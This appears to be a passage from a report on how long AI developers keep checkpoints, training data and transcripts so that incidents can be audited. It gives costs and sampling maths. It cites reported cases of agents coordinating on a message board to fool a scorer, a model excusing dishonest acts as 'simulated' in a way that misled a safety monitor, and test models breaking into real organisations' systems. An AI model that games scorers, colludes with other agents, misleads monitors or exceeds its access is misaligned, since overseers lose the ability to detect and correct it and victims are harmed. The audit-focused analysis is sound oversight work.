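The internal-audit list includes a written statement of how much risk the company will accept. This record is easy to forget, but it lets an auditor check the release decision against it. The list leaves out the training text, the optimizer state and the training transcripts, and it gives no retention periods. It is only a set of examples, so the omissions may not be deliberate, but they matter because one of the suggested checks is to trace a worrying output back to its source in the training data. An auditor can't finish that check with lineage records alone if the company has deleted the text.

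### The schedule

Most periods in the schedule start from the model's *last use*, the last day anyone inside or outside the company runs it. This prevents the periods from running out while customers still rely on the model. Before applying the schedule, the company deletes what it may not lawfully keep and sets aside anything under a legal hold.

| Record | Question it answers | Cheaper substitute | Form kept | Period | What extends it |
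|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision papers, including objections | Who decided, and what did they know? | None | Signed originals, with hashes | 25 years after last use | An open case |
| Released weights and rejected finalists | How does the model do on a new test? | None | Weights-only checkpoints, with tokenizer, instructions and software | 25 years after last use | A model built from them is still in use |
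| 20 full checkpoints at stage boundaries | Did training go as declared? What caused a fault? | A signed replay report, for the first question only | Full checkpoints, most of them later cut to weights | All 20 until an auditor has replayed a sample; then five for as long as the training text | An unexplained fault |
| 200 weights-only checkpoints, mostly between them | When did a skill or fault appear? | Fewer checkpoints, with wider gaps | Weights only | 10 years after last use | An unexplained fault |
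| Data manifest | What did the company collect, and when did the model read it? | None | Sources, dates, hashes and reading order | 25 years after last use | An open case |
| Training text, filtered and ordered | What did the model read? | The manifest, if another copy turns up | Sealed copy | 2 years after last use | An unexplained fault |
| Raw text | What did the filter remove? | Filtering code and a sample | Everything, then 1% of the removed documents | Everything until release; the sample for as long as the training text | A dispute about the data |
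| Evaluation transcripts that decided the release | Is the published score right? | None | Complete, with scoring code and final states | 10 years after last use | An open case |
| Routine transcripts | What else did the model do? | Flagged runs and a sample | Everything, then the substitute | Everything until 2 years after last use; the substitute for 10 | A serious alert |
| Logs of services that agents share | What did agents tell one another? | None | Complete, with a time for each entry | As for routine transcripts; 10 years if linked to a flagged run | A serious alert |

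The 25-year period comes from the EU's rule for clinical trials. Decision papers take up so little space that a shorter period would save almost no storage.

An investigator who suspects a batch of training text needs both the text and a full checkpoint from which to retrain without that batch. The last five full checkpoints therefore expire at the same time as the training text. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of incidents like the Hugging Face attack to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts or environments, search the training data with classifiers and, ideally, retrain without parts of the data. Under this schedule, they could do all of that until two years after last use. After that, they could still run the models, but they would have only some of the transcripts and none of the training text apart from what the manifest records.

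Where the table gives no substitute for the weights, keeping only a hash of them would not be enough. Xia and colleagues' archive of their replay experiments lists 172 large checkpoint files by hash and location but doesn't include the files. Readers can inspect the recorded verdicts and recompute the reported summaries, but they can't rerun all the audits.

When an event extends the retention period, the extension has to cover every related checkpoint, but a company may not know where they all are. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the model family behind the Hugging Face attack by 23 July, then found another checkpoint in the family and shut it down on 29 July. A list of checkpoints, updated whenever someone copies one, would make holds and deletions more reliable.

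### About 5% of the checkpoints' space

Twenty full checkpoints at 14 terabytes each take up 280 terabytes. Two hundred weights-only checkpoints at 2 terabytes each, including the released weights and any rejected finalist, take up 400 terabytes. The total is 680 terabytes, about 5% of the 14,000 terabytes needed to keep all 1,000 full checkpoints. At the August 2026 disk price, one copy costs about $28,000, compared with $567,000 for all 1,000.

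The filtered training text adds 80 terabytes and all the transcripts about 8. A manifest of all the raw text takes up another 40 terabytes, half as much as the filtered text, if the average document has 1,000 tokens and each entry takes 200 bytes. With the checkpoints, the total is about 810 terabytes, or $33,000 of disk. Until release, the company also has to store 800 terabytes of raw text.

Compression could reduce this further. *BitSnap* (2025) reports shrinking model weights by a factor of 16 and optimizer states by a factor of 2, partly by quantization, which stores numbers less precisely. If the factor of 16 held for this model, the company would save about $15,000 on the weights-only series. That saving is too small to justify the risk that an auditor would test a slightly different model from the one the company trained.

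The number of full checkpoints is the most debatable part of the schedule. With 20, repeating the training between one checkpoint and the next would cost about $25 million on average. Keeping another 30 would cut that to $10 million and require about $17,000 of disk. A company that thinks a replay is at all likely should keep the extra checkpoints for at least the first few years, while it still has the chips to run one.

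Some skills form in the first 2% of training, but a company that saves 1,000 weights-only checkpoints at even intervals has only 20 from that period. Engineers would have to save extra checkpoints early on to cover it better, so they need the schedule before training starts.

### How large a sample

The model's reinforcement learning produced 100 million routine transcripts. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *f* of them, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains it at least once follows from the same reasoning as for random checks of training segments:

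1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, a random sample of 30,000 has a 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95%, chance of including at least one example. For a behaviour that occurs with frequency *f*, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3/*f*. The size of the whole collection hardly matters, so 30,000 would be enough for a billion transcripts too.

But such a sample would contain only about three examples, and someone would still have to recognise them. Three may be enough to show that the behaviour exists, but not what sets it off. A 1% sample (a million transcripts) would contain about 100 examples and take up only 80 gigabytes.

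The company can also improve the sample by choosing which tasks and which stage of training it comes from. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training attempts, Anthropic found the model excusing reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These attempts were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a computer screen, some of which had no working solution. On tasks of this type, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. A sample of 300 attempts at these tasks would have an 86% chance of containing the behaviour if it came from early in training, but a 34% chance if it came from late in training.

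It would therefore be better to sample each family of tasks separately at the beginning, middle and end of training. With 1,000 families and 300 attempts per family at each stage, that comes to 900,000 transcripts, still under 1% of the total.

Sampling works much less well for rare, serious events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The search found six runs in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems, because a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet. Four of the runs belonged to one incident, and the other two were each a separate incident.

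If the company had kept a random 30,000 of those runs, the sample would have had a 76% chance of including at least one of the six, but only about a 3% chance of including runs from all three incidents. Anthropic could at first reach two of the three victims. Neither had noticed the intrusion, and with only a sample of the runs, Anthropic might never have been able to tell them about it.

### Twelve agents out of 1,200

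In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents used the message board. A 1% sample would have kept about 12 of their transcripts and would almost certainly have revealed that the agents were communicating, so it would count as a success under the formula above.

An investigator could not have worked out from those 12 transcripts how the attack happened. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent organised much of the earlier work on fooling the scorer, and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The sample would have had a 1% chance of including that agent's transcript, and a one in 10,000 chance of including both sides of any given exchange between two agents. Even a 10% sample would contain both sides of only 1% of exchanges.

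The formula treats each transcript as a separate piece of evidence, which is reasonable when agents work alone. When they work together, the company has to keep or delete their transcripts as a group. If someone flags one run, the company should also keep every run that could reach the same shared service in that period, along with the service's logs. If that meant keeping 30,000 runs of ten million tokens each, they would take up 1.2 terabytes, or about $50 of disk.

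### Waiting before deleting

This rule helps only if the other transcripts still exist when someone raises the flag, so the company has to wait before deleting anything. In a sample audit finding, Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping flagged sessions for a period such as 90 days. Waiting 90 days before deleting any transcript would barely have been long enough in the Hugging Face case.

Anthropic took longer to find one of its incidents. Its first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Under a 90-day rule for unflagged transcripts, the company would have deleted the transcript of that incident by the beginning of May.

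In the schedule, the company keeps the transcripts until two years after last use. It should keep them sealed during that time, because they would be useful to rivals. In these cases, somebody noticed the problem in under eight months, but the cases don't include problems that nobody noticed.

Both staff and software should be able to flag a run. Around 26 May, nearly eight weeks before the July alert, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. If that observation had automatically suspended deletion, the company would have kept the records whether or not it understood the observation's importance at the time.

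Software flags can be wrong because a model's reasoning can mislead the monitor that reads it. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. But in another incident, the monitor probably would have noticed nothing if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. The company should therefore use monitors both with and without the reasoning, and keep any run that either version flags. If the monitors flagged 3% of the training transcripts, keeping them all would take only 240 gigabytes.

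Before deleting the rest of the transcripts, the company should search them once more with the best model it has by then. Anthropic's second search shows that this is practical on a large scale. A first pass checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

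If a first pass picked out the same share of the hypothetical company's 100 million training transcripts, a model would have to read about 38 billion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $38,000, compared with $2 million to read everything. The saving depends on knowing what to look for. Anthropic could search for web addresses because it already knew that internet access was the problem, but nobody can search this way for a fault they haven't thought of. To look for such faults, the company could have the model read a fresh random sample in full, and postpone the deletion if the model finds something new.
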